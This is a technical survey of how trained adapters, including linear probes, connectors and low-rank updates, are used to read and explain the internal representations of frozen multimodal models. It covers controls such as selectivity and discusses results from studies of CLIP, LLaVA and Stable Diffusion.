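# Trained adapters as tools for reading and explaining the representations of frozen multimodal models

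## Frozen multimodal models, adapters and the three questions asked of them

A multimodal model is a neural network that works with more than one kind of data, such as photographs, sound and text. It converts all of them into vectors, which are often thousands of numbers long. If the input is a photograph of a yellow taxi, nobody can recognize the taxi or its color by looking at the vectors. One way to find out what the vectors contain is to keep the model unchanged (frozen), attach a small trainable network (an adapter), and see what the adapter can extract from the vectors or do with them.

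A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vectors by matrices of learned numbers, called weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the resulting vectors on. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one piece of input, which may be a token (a word or fragment of a word), a patch of an image, or a patch at one step of generating an image. Unlike the weights, activations change with the input.

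Training sets a model's weights by gradient descent. A loss function measures how wrong the output is, and an optimiser uses the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight to move that weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This repeats over many batches of examples. Freezing a model means leaving its weights out of the update. The derivatives still pass backwards through the frozen layers, so a small module at the front of a large model can be trained on errors in the model's output.

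### One taxi, three models

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. One encoder turns the taxi photograph into a single vector, and another turns a caption into a vector with the same number of dimensions. CLIP scores the match by cosine similarity, the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a batch of N pairs, training computes all N × N similarities, raises the N that belong to real pairs and lowers the other N² − N. The batches held 32,768 pairs, so each photograph was compared with 32,767 wrong captions at a time. After training, the vector for the taxi photograph should lie nearer to "a photo of a taxi" than to "a photo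 of a bus", so CLIP can classify images without any labelled examples. It can compare the photograph with captions it is given, but it cannot write one.

A vision-language model can write because its output end is a language model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early example, LLaVA, which connects CLIP's image encoder to the language model Vicuna with a single matrix. The encoder produces a grid of feature vectors Z, one per patch of the image. The matrix W converts them into visual tokens, H = W·Z, which have the same width as the language model's word embeddings. The language model processes these tokens layer by layer as if they were words, together with a question such as "What colour is the taxi?". An unembedding matrix then converts the last vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and "yellow" should score highest if the taxi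 is yellow. In Qwen3-VL-4B, a later model used as an example in *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026), this last step converts 2,560 numbers into 151,936 scores.

In most current models, the image comes before the question, and each position can draw only on earlier positions. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused* that the visual tokens therefore cannot contain any information from the question. If a colour can be read from those tokens, it did not come from the question's wording.

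Text-to-image diffusion models run the other way, from the words "a yellow taxi" to a picture. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, describe the usual design. During training, an encoder compresses the taxi photograph into a smaller array, the latent z₀, and random noise ε is mixed in:

zₜ = αₜz₀ + σₜε

Here αₜ and σₜ set the proportions of picture and noise at step t. The network learns to predict the noise from zₜ, the step and the prompt. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each denoising step. A decoder then turns the final latent into pixels.

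Many recent diffusion models are transformers, like language models, and treat the latent as a sequence of patches. Each activation is therefore identified by its layer (or "block"), denoising step and patch. Yamamoto and colleagues studied Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has 24 blocks, and ran it for 28 steps, producing 672 activations for each patch of a picture. The taxi's colour could become readable at any of them, quite possibly while the picture is still a blur.

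### What an adapter is and where it sits

An adapter, in the broad sense, is any small trainable module attached to a frozen model, from one added vector to a network of tens of millions of parameters. Usage varies. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, keep the word for extra layers inserted in series into a transformer, whereas *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*, a 2024 essay, defines it as a lightweight network that maps one vector space to another. The basic form for such a map is

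f(h) = Wh + b

where h is an activation, W a trained matrix and b a trained vector, the bias, which is added whatever h happens to be.

An adapter is a connector when it maps the output of one model into the input space of another. LLaVA's projection matrix is a connector with no bias. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) trained a larger connector, a nonlinear network of about 50 million parameters, between a frozen vision encoder and GLM-5.2, a frozen text-only language model with 743 billion parameters. The connector is roughly 0.007% of the language model's size. A connector can also join two vision models. The essay's example is DINO, an image model trained without any text. An adapter from DINO's vectors to CLIP's makes it possible to compare DINO's version of the taxi with CLIP's vector for the word "taxi".

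An adapter can instead help produce a result that a person reads. If f(h) has one output per colour and the highest output is the prediction, f is a linear probe. The result can also be a written description. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) take an activation from a language model, apply f, and put the resulting vector in place of one token in a prompt that asks what that token means. The same frozen model then writes a description. They tried adapters ranging from a single trained number to a full matrix, all on text-only models, though the mathematics is the same wherever h comes from.

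The remaining place is inside the model, alongside one of its own weight matrices. This is the low-rank update, or LoRA, that Hu and colleagues introduced:

W' = W + BA

W now denotes the frozen matrix. If W has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k, with the rank r far smaller than d or k. The layer passes the input x through both W and BA and adds the results, giving Wx + BAx. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the frozen one until training changes it. Yamamoto and colleagues added this kind of update to their diffusion model to push its pictures toward a chosen attribute.

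The language model Llama-3.1-8B has a width of 4,096, so a full matrix from that width to itself has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 entries. A rank-16 update BA needs 4,096 × 16 entries for B and 16 × 4,096 for A, a total of 131,072, which is 128 times fewer. However, BA can change the layer's output along at most 16 independent directions, which are learned during training.

### Why freeze the model

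Hu and colleagues froze the model's weights to save resources. With adapters of rank 4 on two kinds of matrix in GPT-3, the file stored for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Researchers who want to understand a model have another reason to freeze it. Earlier work had fine-tuned language models to answer questions about activations, and Pepper and colleagues object that fine-tuning may change the representations under study. If the weights stay fixed and the adapter only reads, the taxi photograph produces the same activations before and after training, so any gain in what can be read from them is due to the adapter. Lee and colleagues make a similar case for connectors and describe their frozen setup as a "controlled instrument" for studying how visual capability arrives.

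What freezing preserves depends on where the adapter sits. A readout doesn't change the model's activations. A connector doesn't change the language model's weights but supplies its input, so the visual tokens inside GLM-5.2 exist only because of the adapter. A low-rank update changes the activations downstream of it, and recovering the original model requires removing the update, BA. A model that is frozen during an experiment may also have been trained on images beforehand. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages: the first updated only the projection matrix, on 595,000 image-text pairs, and the second updated the language model as well. The language model in the released LLaVA has therefore already been adjusted to images, unlike Lee and colleagues' GLM-5.2.

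The argument also has a flaw, because the adapter is trained and can learn the information it is supposed to reveal. Suppose an activation encodes the taxi's shape but not its colour. An adapter trained on street photographs can learn to associate taxi-shaped activations with the label "yellow". It will then do well on a test set full of yellow taxis, even though the colour information comes from its own weights and not from the activation.

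Pepper and colleagues measured a mild version of this. In one of their experiments, the bias b alone accounted for about 85% of the improvement in loss. The bias is identical for every activation, so it carries no information about a particular one. It probably sets what sort of phrase the model produces. The improvement in loss therefore doesn't show whether the adapter also conveys information specific to each activation. A separate test on topics absent from training showed that it does. Their best adapter led to the right topic as the first match about 94% of the time, against about 1% with no training, and a constant vector could not do that.

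Most of this work therefore includes controls, such as retraining a probe on shuffled labels or repeating a test with the image or activation withheld (a blind control). Blind scores can be high. Guessing yields 12.2% on MMMU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark of questions about images. Lee and colleagues found that GLM-5.2 scored 42.3% on it without the images and 56.8% with them, so only the difference of 14.5 points is evidence about vision.

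### Present, used, faithful

Suppose now that the taxi is green. A probe on an activation halfway through a vision-language model returns "green", but the model answers "yellow" when asked for the colour. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations injected into it, receives the same activation and answers "blue". The results are consistent because they bear on three separate claims. The colour is *present* if it can be recovered from the activation, and it is *used* if the model's own output depends on it. A description is *faithful* if it correctly states what the activation encodes.

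Probes address the first claim. Linear probes can show that a concept is decodable without showing that the model relies on it, which De Senneville and colleagues list as a standard weakness of the method. A low score is also inconclusive. *KamonBench* (2026), which trains probes on models that describe Japanese family crests, notes that a linear probe can miss information stored in a nonlinear form. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) likewise does not treat low probe scores as proof that the information is absent.

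The gap between present and used seems to be common in practice. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines pictures in which the number of some feature differs from the familiar one, a situation much like the green taxi. The study took cases where a Qwen model gave the familiar number anyway. In 49.8% of them for the 3-billion-parameter version, and 62.5% for the 7-billion one, a probe at some intermediate layer put more than half its probability on the true count. (The figures cover only layers where the probe was over 90% accurate on held-out examples.)

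Veikherman and colleagues estimated how often a model's visual tokens hold evidence for the right answer when the model gives a wrong one, such as calling a red traffic light green. They asked two models of about 7 billion parameters, LLaVA and Qwen, for the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs, then used a probe to check the visual tokens behind the wrong answers. They estimate that the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because a probe can be wrong, they repeated the measurement with noise over the object and used the result to derive lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. These bounds hold if the probe's behaviour on the altered images is a conservative guide to its error rates.

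They then increased the model's attention to the object in question. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of those where it had not, which supports their interpretation. But about three quarters of the errors in the first group remained, so either the intervention was crude or much of what the probe could extract was not in a form the model could use.

To show that a model uses a piece of information, one has to change that information inside the model and observe the output. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of false alarms in hazard detection on construction sites, uses probes at every layer to test whether the relation between the objects is recoverable, then intervenes separately to test whether that relation affects the answer. In the taxi example, one would replace the part of the activation that encodes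 green with one that encodes red and ask the question again.

Faithfulness is a claim about the explainer, and a description can be unfaithful even when it is true of the picture. In an example from the 2024 essay, its author and colleagues gave GPT-4o images of frogs with a heatmap showing where one unit inside a vision model was active. The active regions were the leaves, but GPT-4o kept naming the frogs. Anyone checking the descriptions against the images would have accepted them, because the images did contain frogs.

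The same difficulty arises when scoring an oracle. Yamamoto and colleagues trained one to answer questions about a picture from the diffusion model's activations partway through generation, and had another language model judge its answers against the finished picture. Accuracy was low when they withheld the activations or shuffled them between questions, so the correct answers depended on the activations for the picture in question. This is good evidence that the activations contained the information, but it doesn't show whether the diffusion model was using it at that step. A wrong answer could mean either that the activations lacked the relevant information or that the oracle misread them.

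## Training a readout for a known property

The simplest way to study an activation with an adapter is to pick one property, such as the colour of a taxi or the distance of each pixel from the camera, and train a small readout to predict it. A good score on new images is evidence that the property is present in the activation. This evidence is weaker the more the readout could have learned by itself, and most of the theory of probing deals with that problem.

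### Building a readout

The researcher runs the frozen model on many images and saves the activations at a chosen layer. *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (Sheta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced VLM-Lens, a toolkit that extracts activations from any layer of 16 open vision-language models and their variants.

Each activation then needs a label, which may come from a dataset or from another model that already estimates depth or outlines objects. The researcher trains the readout on some of the labelled activations and tests it on the rest. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*, which tests probes on 14 frozen image encoders, keeps all the examples of an object in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise a probe could get test answers right by matching an object to its label from training.

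For an activation h and a property with a fixed set of answers, a linear probe is

p(y | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

The matrix A has one row per answer, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. To predict a number, such as depth, A needs only one row, whose output is the prediction. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the entries of h.

A small nonlinear network puts a hidden layer in between:

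p(y | h) = softmax(W₂ g(W₁h))

where g replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a model marked yellow taxis by giving two entries of h the same sign. No linear probe could detect that rule, but this network could. It also has far more room to learn things of its own. With 1,280 numbers in the activation and four possible colours, A has 5,120 entries, while a network with 1,000 hidden units has about 1.28 million weights.

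The third kind of readout is a low-rank update, which the researcher trains until the model outputs the property itself, for example a depth map instead of a picture. A successful update is weaker evidence than a successful probe that the property was present in the original activations, because the update changes the activations downstream of it and all the remaining layers can then help compute the answer. Success shows that the frozen weights are a good starting point for computing depth, but the original activations may never have contained depth in any direct form.

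### Depth and surfaces in image generators

Two studies from 2023 established this approach for image generators, one with linear probes and the other with low-rank updates. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) tested whether Stable Diffusion v1 represents depth even though it was trained without depth information. They generated 1,000 images in 15 denoising steps each and labelled the finished images with two existing vision models. TRACER outlined the most prominent object, and MiDaS estimated relative depth. After discarding distorted, offensive and flat images (such as black-and-white comics), they used 246 of the remaining 617 for training and 371 for testing.

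They trained a separate probe for each of the model's 16 self-attention layers at each of the 15 steps. The depth probe was

d̂ = Interp(Wh)

The depth probe applies one row of weights W at every position of the picture, and the function Interp enlarges the coarse result to 512 × 512 pixels. Each layer has between 320 and 1,280 numbers at each position, so no depth probe had more than 1,280 weights. The score for the prominent object was the Dice coefficient, 2|P ∩ T| / (|P| + |T|), where P is the predicted region and T is the labelled one. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The score for depth was the root mean squared error, where lower is better.

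At the last step, the probes reached a Dice coefficient of 0.85 and a depth error of 0.47. As a control, Chen and colleagues trained the same probes on a copy of the network with random weights, and the best results were a Dice coefficient of 0.30 and a depth error of 0.95. The trained network's activations therefore contain information that the architecture and the probe alone don't provide.

The probes worked surprisingly early, scoring 0.84 and 0.53 at step 5, when the decoded picture still looks like noise to a person. In one example, a hotel room, MiDaS could not recover the layout from the partly denoised picture until step 11. The compressed latent doesn't seem to hold the information in a simple form either, because probes on the network that decodes it did much worse at step 5, scoring 0.15 and 0.96. The denoising network apparently computes the layout early. Chen and colleagues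 also edited the activations to test whether the model uses them, and objects in the finished pictures moved accordingly.

Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models*, chose the low-rank update. They looked for four properties: surface normals (the direction each surface faces), depth, albedo (a surface's colour without the effect of lighting) and shading. If G is the generator, z its input, Φ an existing model that estimates the property and θ the added weights, training minimises

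E_z [ d(G_θ(z), Φ(G(z))) ]

The distance d compares the adapted generator's output with Φ's estimate for the picture that the original generator makes from the same input. For Stable Diffusion, they fed in a picture and trained the network to return a property such as its surface normals in a single step. At their usual rank of 8, the update had 1.59 million weights, which is only 0.17% of the model but over a thousand times the size of Chen and colleagues' largest depth probe.

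The method recovered the properties from most of the generators tested, which included three designs. It was also compared with linear probes and with retraining the whole network. The mean error in surface direction, in degrees, was as follows:

| Labelled images | Linear probe | Retraining everything | Low-rank update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 29.1 | 34.4 | 27.7 |
| 1,000 | 28.5 | 25.2 | 22.2 |
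| 4,000 | 28.5 | 28.0 | 20.3 |
| 16,000 | 28.2 | 27.4 | 21.3 |

Du and colleagues conclude that information about surfaces is spread across the network, so a probe that reads one layer at a time cannot recover it. They may be right, but the results would look much the same if the adapter were learning to compute surface normals rather than exposing normals already there. With 250 labels, the low-rank update was only 1.4 degrees better than the linear probe. Most of its lead appeared as labels were added, while the probe barely improved.

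As a control, they trained the same update on a randomly initialised copy of the denoising network. The update failed to recover surface normals, though they show this only in pictures and give no score. This suggests that the update can't recover normals alone. However, a network trained on images also has features for edges, textures and object parts, and the update might assemble normals from those. A random network lacks these features too, so the control doesn't show whether the trained network already represents normals or the update assembles them from other features.

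Du and colleagues also recovered surface properties more accurately from generators that make better pictures. Across three models trained on faces, the error in surface normals fell from 20.0 to 16.9 to 15.3 degrees as picture quality rose. StyleGAN-XL makes poor pictures when trained on the broader ImageNet collection, and they could not recover albedo or shading from it. These results fit their view that learning to make realistic pictures involves learning about surfaces, but three models of different designs are weak evidence for a trend. They acknowledge that it is unclear how the generators use this information.

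Later probes on diffusion models also have practical uses. Yamamoto and colleagues, whose own reader answers open questions in words, mention lightweight probes that predict the quality of the final image from intermediate states, so a system can abandon a bad image early. For this, the probe only has to predict well, whether or not the model "represents" quality.

### Vision-language models that do worse than their own encoders

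A readout can also provide a baseline for evaluating the model it is attached to. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) connected each of four image encoders to the language model Vicuna. On the same visual tasks, they compared the complete model's answers to multiple-choice questions with answers read directly from the encoder.

Only the depth task used a trained direct readout, so the results on the other five tasks can't be due to a probe learning the task by itself. In the matching tasks, a dot marks a point in one picture, and four lettered dots mark candidates in another. The readout takes the encoder's vector for the patch under each dot and picks the candidate with the highest cosine similarity to the reference.

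The table gives the percentages of correct answers for the encoder DINOv2. "Blind" means that the vision-language model received a blank image.

| Task | Guessing | Direct readout | Vision-language model | Blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching parts of similar objects | 25 | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Matching points across lighting or viewpoint | 25 | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Which of two objects is closer | 50 | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
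| Matching parts with the same function | 25 | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Which picture shares an art style | 50 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Finding the different 3D object | 25–33 | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

The direct readout did better than the vision-language model every time, including with the other three encoders. The vision-language model often did about as well without the picture as with it. The encoders' ranking also depended on the method. DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of the six tasks when read directly, but it never gave the best vision-language model.

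Fu and colleagues then looked for where the information is lost. The same readouts kept working on the visual tokens through the connector and most of the language model's layers, with some sharp drops at the last layer. Adding up to ten trained vectors to the prompt helped little, so the prompt's wording was not the main problem. They then trained low-rank updates on the encoder, the connector or the language model, with 16.7 million weights in each case. Updating the language model gave the largest gains on most tasks and also increased attention to the marked points. They conclude that the language model fails to use information available to it.

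The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because the readout receives the positions of the dots and a rule for comparing them. The vision-language model has to find the dots, connect them with letters, and understand from the question what kind of match is wanted. These extra steps may explain part of the gap, as the increased attention to the dots also suggests. The vision-language model still fails the task, but it is unclear which part of the task causes the failure.

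Other work has found similar gaps. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, compared models' answers with probes trained on the encoder, the connector's output and the language model's output. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), a study of comparisons between images, cites later research linking the gap to whether the things being compared have names. That would help explain the matching tasks, since most points on a surface have no ordinary name.

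*Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) examines how well vision-language models judge the steepness of a surface's slant from changes in its texture. The models do badly, but linear probes on the image encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-3B predicted one measure of slant, optical slant, with an R² (the share of variation a prediction accounts for) of 0.988. The same probe reached only 0.031 on the patch embeddings, the vectors that enter the encoder's first block. The study locates the bottleneck at the interface between vision and language.

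### What a probe's accuracy means

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed the best-known check on how much a probe has learned by itself. They worked with ELMo, a language model whose activations represent words in context, and trained probes to predict each word's part of speech. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed. If "taxi" drew "verb", it was a verb in every sentence. A probe can do well here only by identifying each word and memorising its arbitrary label. Selectivity is the difference:

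selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Their linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, even though the two probes were almost equally accurate on real parts of speech. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the network's selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, a common method for reducing overfitting, didn't reliably increase selectivity.

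Suppose, for example, that the property is a car's colour, the photographs show a few hundred car models, and the control task assigns each car model a random colour.

| Invented probes | Real colours | Random colours | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 92% | 70% | 22 points |
| Large | 97% | 95% | 2 points |

The large probe is more accurate, but it can learn almost any assignment of colours to cars, so its 97% accuracy is weak evidence about how the activation represents colour. The small probe's 92% is stronger evidence, because it does much worse when the labels are arbitrary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that low selectivity means one can't tell what the probe relied on. The large probe's low selectivity therefore isn't evidence that colour is absent.

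The random labels have to follow some structure that a probe could exploit, such as word identity in Hewitt and Liang's task or the car model in the example. If each photograph were given its own random colour, no probe could predict the colours of new photographs, and the control score would only measure luck. Shuffled labels are still useful for measuring luck. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* shuffles the labels 1,000 times and marks a probe's score if it beats 95% of the shuffled scores. This test guards against chance results, but a probe that memorises car models could still pass it.

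*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of text-only models, shows how to design a control for a specific shortcut. Its probes predict which states from a chain of reasoning lead to the right answer when patched into the model. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes outperformed this control.

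For continuous properties such as depth, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) replaces the difference with a ratio:

probe error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task ÷ error on the control task)

The measure is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better on real labels than on permuted ones. With Chen and colleagues' random network as the control instead, it is 1 − 0.47/0.95, or about 0.51, so the error was about half as large with the trained network's activations as with the random network's.

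Control tasks also have a weakness, because selectivity penalizes a probe for control-task accuracy that comes partly from information in the activation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on random parts of speech, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. It was the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, but other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't contain anything useful for a random task, since the random label depends on the word and activations usually identify the word. This fits Hewitt and Liang's results, in which ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 points against 31.4). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

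### Must a good probe be simple?

Pimentel and others have made a more basic objection. The information that an activation h carries about a property Y is

I(Y; h) = H(Y) − H(Y | h)

where H(Y) measures the uncertainty about Y in bits and H(Y | h) the uncertainty that remains once h is known. This quantity doesn't depend on any probe. A probe's average error, measured in bits on new data, can never be lower than H(Y | h), so each probe gives a lower estimate of the information, and the best probe gives the closest one. On this view, preferring the 92% probe to the 97% one means choosing the worse measurement.

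As mathematics this is correct, and it's a fair warning against reading a simple probe's failure as absence. The trouble is that the quantity isn't very useful for comparing layers. Processing a picture can't add information about it, so

I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; picture)

By this measure, no layer of any vision model can beat the raw pixels. Hewitt and Liang note that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that loses no information. In *Anchored, Not Graded*, a linear probe found almost no information about slant in the patch embeddings, even though any such information in the encoder's later blocks had to come through them. The encoder made existing information easier to read, and a probe of unlimited power would not have detected the change.

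Usable information takes this into account. It fixes a family V of allowed probes in advance, for instance all linear ones, and asks how much they can extract:

I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

Here H_V(Y | h) is the lowest average log loss, in bits, that any probe in V achieves when given h, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without h. If four car colours are equally common, H_V(Y) is 2 bits. If the best linear probe has a loss of 0.4 bits per car when given h, linear probes can use 1.6 bits of information about colour. Unlike mutual information, this usable information can increase from layer to layer.

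The reply to Pimentel's objection is that the choice of V is part of the question, and simplicity isn't a virtue in itself. Linear probes are a sensible default because each layer of the model also begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so the next layer could directly pick up any property that a linear probe can read. A large network would be a better choice for finding out what an attacker could extract from the activations.

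Description length measures the effort of learning as well as the final accuracy. Imagine sending someone all the labels when both sides already have the activations. The first block of t₁ labels costs log₂K bits per label, where K is the number of possible answers. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use its probabilities to compress the next block, and repeat:

L = t₁ log₂K − Σₛ log₂ pₛ₋₁(yₛ | hₛ)

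The sum runs over the later blocks s, and pₛ₋₁ is the probe trained on all the blocks before s. A confident mistake adds much more to the sum than a confident correct prediction, which adds almost nothing.

In the invented example, 1,000 cars come in four equally common colours, so encoding their labels without activations takes 2,000 bits. Suppose the labels are split into blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600, with the first block taking 200 bits for either probe. If the small probe averages 1.0, 0.7 and 0.5 bits per label on the other three blocks, the total is 200 + 100 + 140 + 300 = 740 bits. If the large probe averages 1.8, 1.4 and 0.6, the total is 1,020 bits. The large probe may well be more accurate once trained on all the labels, but it needs many more of them to get there. Du and colleagues' low-rank update warrants caution for the same reason, since its advantage came mostly with extra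 labels.

### Predicting the activation from the properties

None of these measures deals fully with properties that occur together, such as being a taxi and being yellow. Probe scores also can't be compared between properties. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from wav2vec2, a speech model. Probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. This doesn't show that the speaker is more important in the model, because the two tasks differ in difficulty.

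Shen and colleagues therefore reverse the direction. Their "encoding probe" is a linear regression that takes the properties as input and predicts the activation. They measure its error as the unexplained variance:

UV = SS_res / SS_tot = 1 − R²

SS_res is the sum of the squared errors and SS_tot the total squared variation of the activations around their mean. They fit the regression with all properties, leave one out, fit it again, and take the increase in UV as that property's contribution. Because the other properties stay in, a property gets credit only for what they can't explain. (An earlier remedy, conditional probing, keeps the usual direction but gives the probe a related variable, such as word identity, alongside the activation.)

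The test used about 230,000 short frames of recorded speech. In the basic wav2vec2 model, acoustic features (such as pitch) and speech-sound features each contributed more than the speaker's identity, although the speaker was easier to decode. The contrast was sharper in a version trained to identify speakers. Probes could still read speech sounds from its top layers better than a simple baseline, but removing the speech-sound features from the regression made hardly any difference, while removing the speaker's identity left the regression explaining almost nothing.

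A second experiment addressed a long-standing concern that probes for grammar merely detect which word is present, since the two properties are correlated. In the text model BERT and in two versions of wav2vec2, leaving out grammatical features increased the error even when features of the words themselves remained. Word features therefore didn't account for all of the grammar, although they contributed more than the grammatical features.

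In the taxi case, we would predict activations from vehicle type and colour together, then from vehicle type alone. If the error didn't change, a probe's success at predicting "yellow" probably came from recognising taxis. The photographs would have to include some green taxis, because regression can't separate two properties that always vary together.

The result also depends on which properties the researcher includes and how they code them. Shen and colleagues warn that a property described by more numbers can appear to contribute more, and that a linear regression may miss nonlinear relationships. The share of variance a property explains also doesn't measure how important it is to the model. Colour, for example, might account for 1% of the variation in an activation and still determine the model's answers to questions about colour.

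## Connecting two frozen models with a trained adapter

A probe can only find properties that somebody has labelled, whereas a connector passes the whole activation to a second frozen model. If that second model is a language model, it can describe whatever it picks up from the activation. If the description fits the image even though the connector is very simple, the two models presumably organise some of their content in similar ways, since the connector could hardly have done the translation by itself.

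This reasoning comes from model stitching, in which researchers join the first part of one network to the last part of another. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes the intuition that if two models work alike internally, swapping layers between them should barely change the output, as long as a small trained layer converts one model's vectors into the other's.

The simplest such layer is a single matrix. Suppose an image encoder places taxis near buses and far from dogs, and a language model arranges the corresponding words in a similar way. A matrix can rotate, stretch or flatten the first arrangement to fit the second, but it applies the same transformation to every image.

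### Training through a frozen language model

Let x be a photograph, q a question about it and a the right answer. The connector P, with trainable weights θ, turns the encoder's patch vectors Z into visual tokens H = P(Z), and the language model f assigns the answer a probability:

p(a | x, q) = f(a | [H; emb(q)])

Here emb(q) stands for the question's word embeddings, and the brackets join the two sequences. Training lowers the average loss over N examples:

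L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | xᵢ, qᵢ)

If the language model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.05 for the yellow taxi, the example adds about 3.0 to the sum. At a probability of 0.5, it adds only 0.7.

If the connector is a matrix W, each visual token is hₖ = Wzₖ, and the derivative that reaches W through the frozen language model is

∂L/∂W = Σₖ (∂L/∂hₖ) zₖᵀ

The first factor gives how changing a visual token would raise or lower the loss, and the second is the encoder's vector for the corresponding patch. The loss depends only on how well the model predicts the right words, so the visual tokens don't have to resemble word embeddings.

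In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder from scratch in this way, through a frozen language model with 7 billion parameters. Without any worked examples in the prompt, the system correctly answered 29.5% of the questions in VQAv2, a benchmark about photographs. A version trained on blacked-out images scored 26.2%, and one whose language model was also trained scored 24.0%. A frozen language model can therefore take in images, but the encoder had been trained to suit it. Comparing two separately trained models requires keeping both frozen.

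### From words to image patches

Ilharco, Zellers and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Contextual Language Models for Common Ground with Visual Representations*, froze both sides and went from text to images. They took the vector that BERT or another text-only model computes for a noun in a caption, such as "cat", and trained a small network to predict an object detector's vector for the cat in the picture. The network was a recurrent layer of 256 units followed by a linear layer, so this map was not linear. The training loss was contrastive:

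L = −E[ log ( exp(v̂·v) / Σ exp(v̂·v′) ) ]

Here v̂ is the network's prediction, v is the correct object's vector, and the sum is over all objects in the batch, including the correct one. As with CLIP, training raises the score of the correct pair relative to the incorrect ones.

The network was trained on 1,400 object categories and tested on another 200. On these unseen categories, the best match for BERT among about 1,000 objects belonged to the right category 88.1% of the time. It was the exact object in the picture 12.0% of the time, against 0.1% by chance. In a smaller test with 100 candidates, people picked the exact object 76% of the time and the network 43%.

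The control task permuted the categories, so that "cat" went with pictures of dogs, "dog" with pictures of trees, and so on. The percentages of matches in the right category were:

| Categories in the test | Real pairs | Permuted pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 90.4 | 41.3 |
| New | 88.1 | 3.0 |

The network partly learned the arbitrary pairing for the categories it trained on but couldn't extend it to new ones. With real pairs, it did almost as well on new categories as on those it had trained on. This is good evidence that the two models organise categories in similar ways, because the positions of known categories predicted the positions of others. However, the object detector had trained on labelled examples from a fixed list of categories that included the 200 test ones, so its vectors were already grouped by named category. That may be why they matched the language model's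 so well.

### One matrix into GPT-J

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) tested how much that kind of supervision matters. Their method, LiMBeR, trains one matrix to map the output of a frozen image encoder into the input space of GPT-J, a frozen language model with 6 billion parameters. They trained the matrix on about 3 million captioned images.

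The experiments compared image encoders trained with different amounts of language. BEIT had learned to fill in hidden parts of images, without any language. NF-ResNet-50 had learned to sort images into labelled categories, and CLIP had learned from full captions. The experiments also included a BEIT trained further on category labels, and encoders with random weights.

The caption scores below use CIDEr-D, which rewards informative words that also occur in human captions. COCO and NoCaps are sets of captioned photographs. The questions come from VQA2, and the prompt for them contained four worked examples.

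| Image encoder | Language in its training | COCO captions | NoCaps captions | Questions right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Full captions | 54.9 | 43.9 | 40.3 |
| BEIT with further training | Category labels | 51.0 | 45.3 | – |
| NF-ResNet-50 | Category labels | 36.2 | 28.5 | 39.2 |
| BEIT | None | 22.3 | 18.9 | 31.7 |
| NF-ResNet-50, random weights | None | 4.8 | 5.0 | 37.4 |
| No image | – | – | – | 37.0 |

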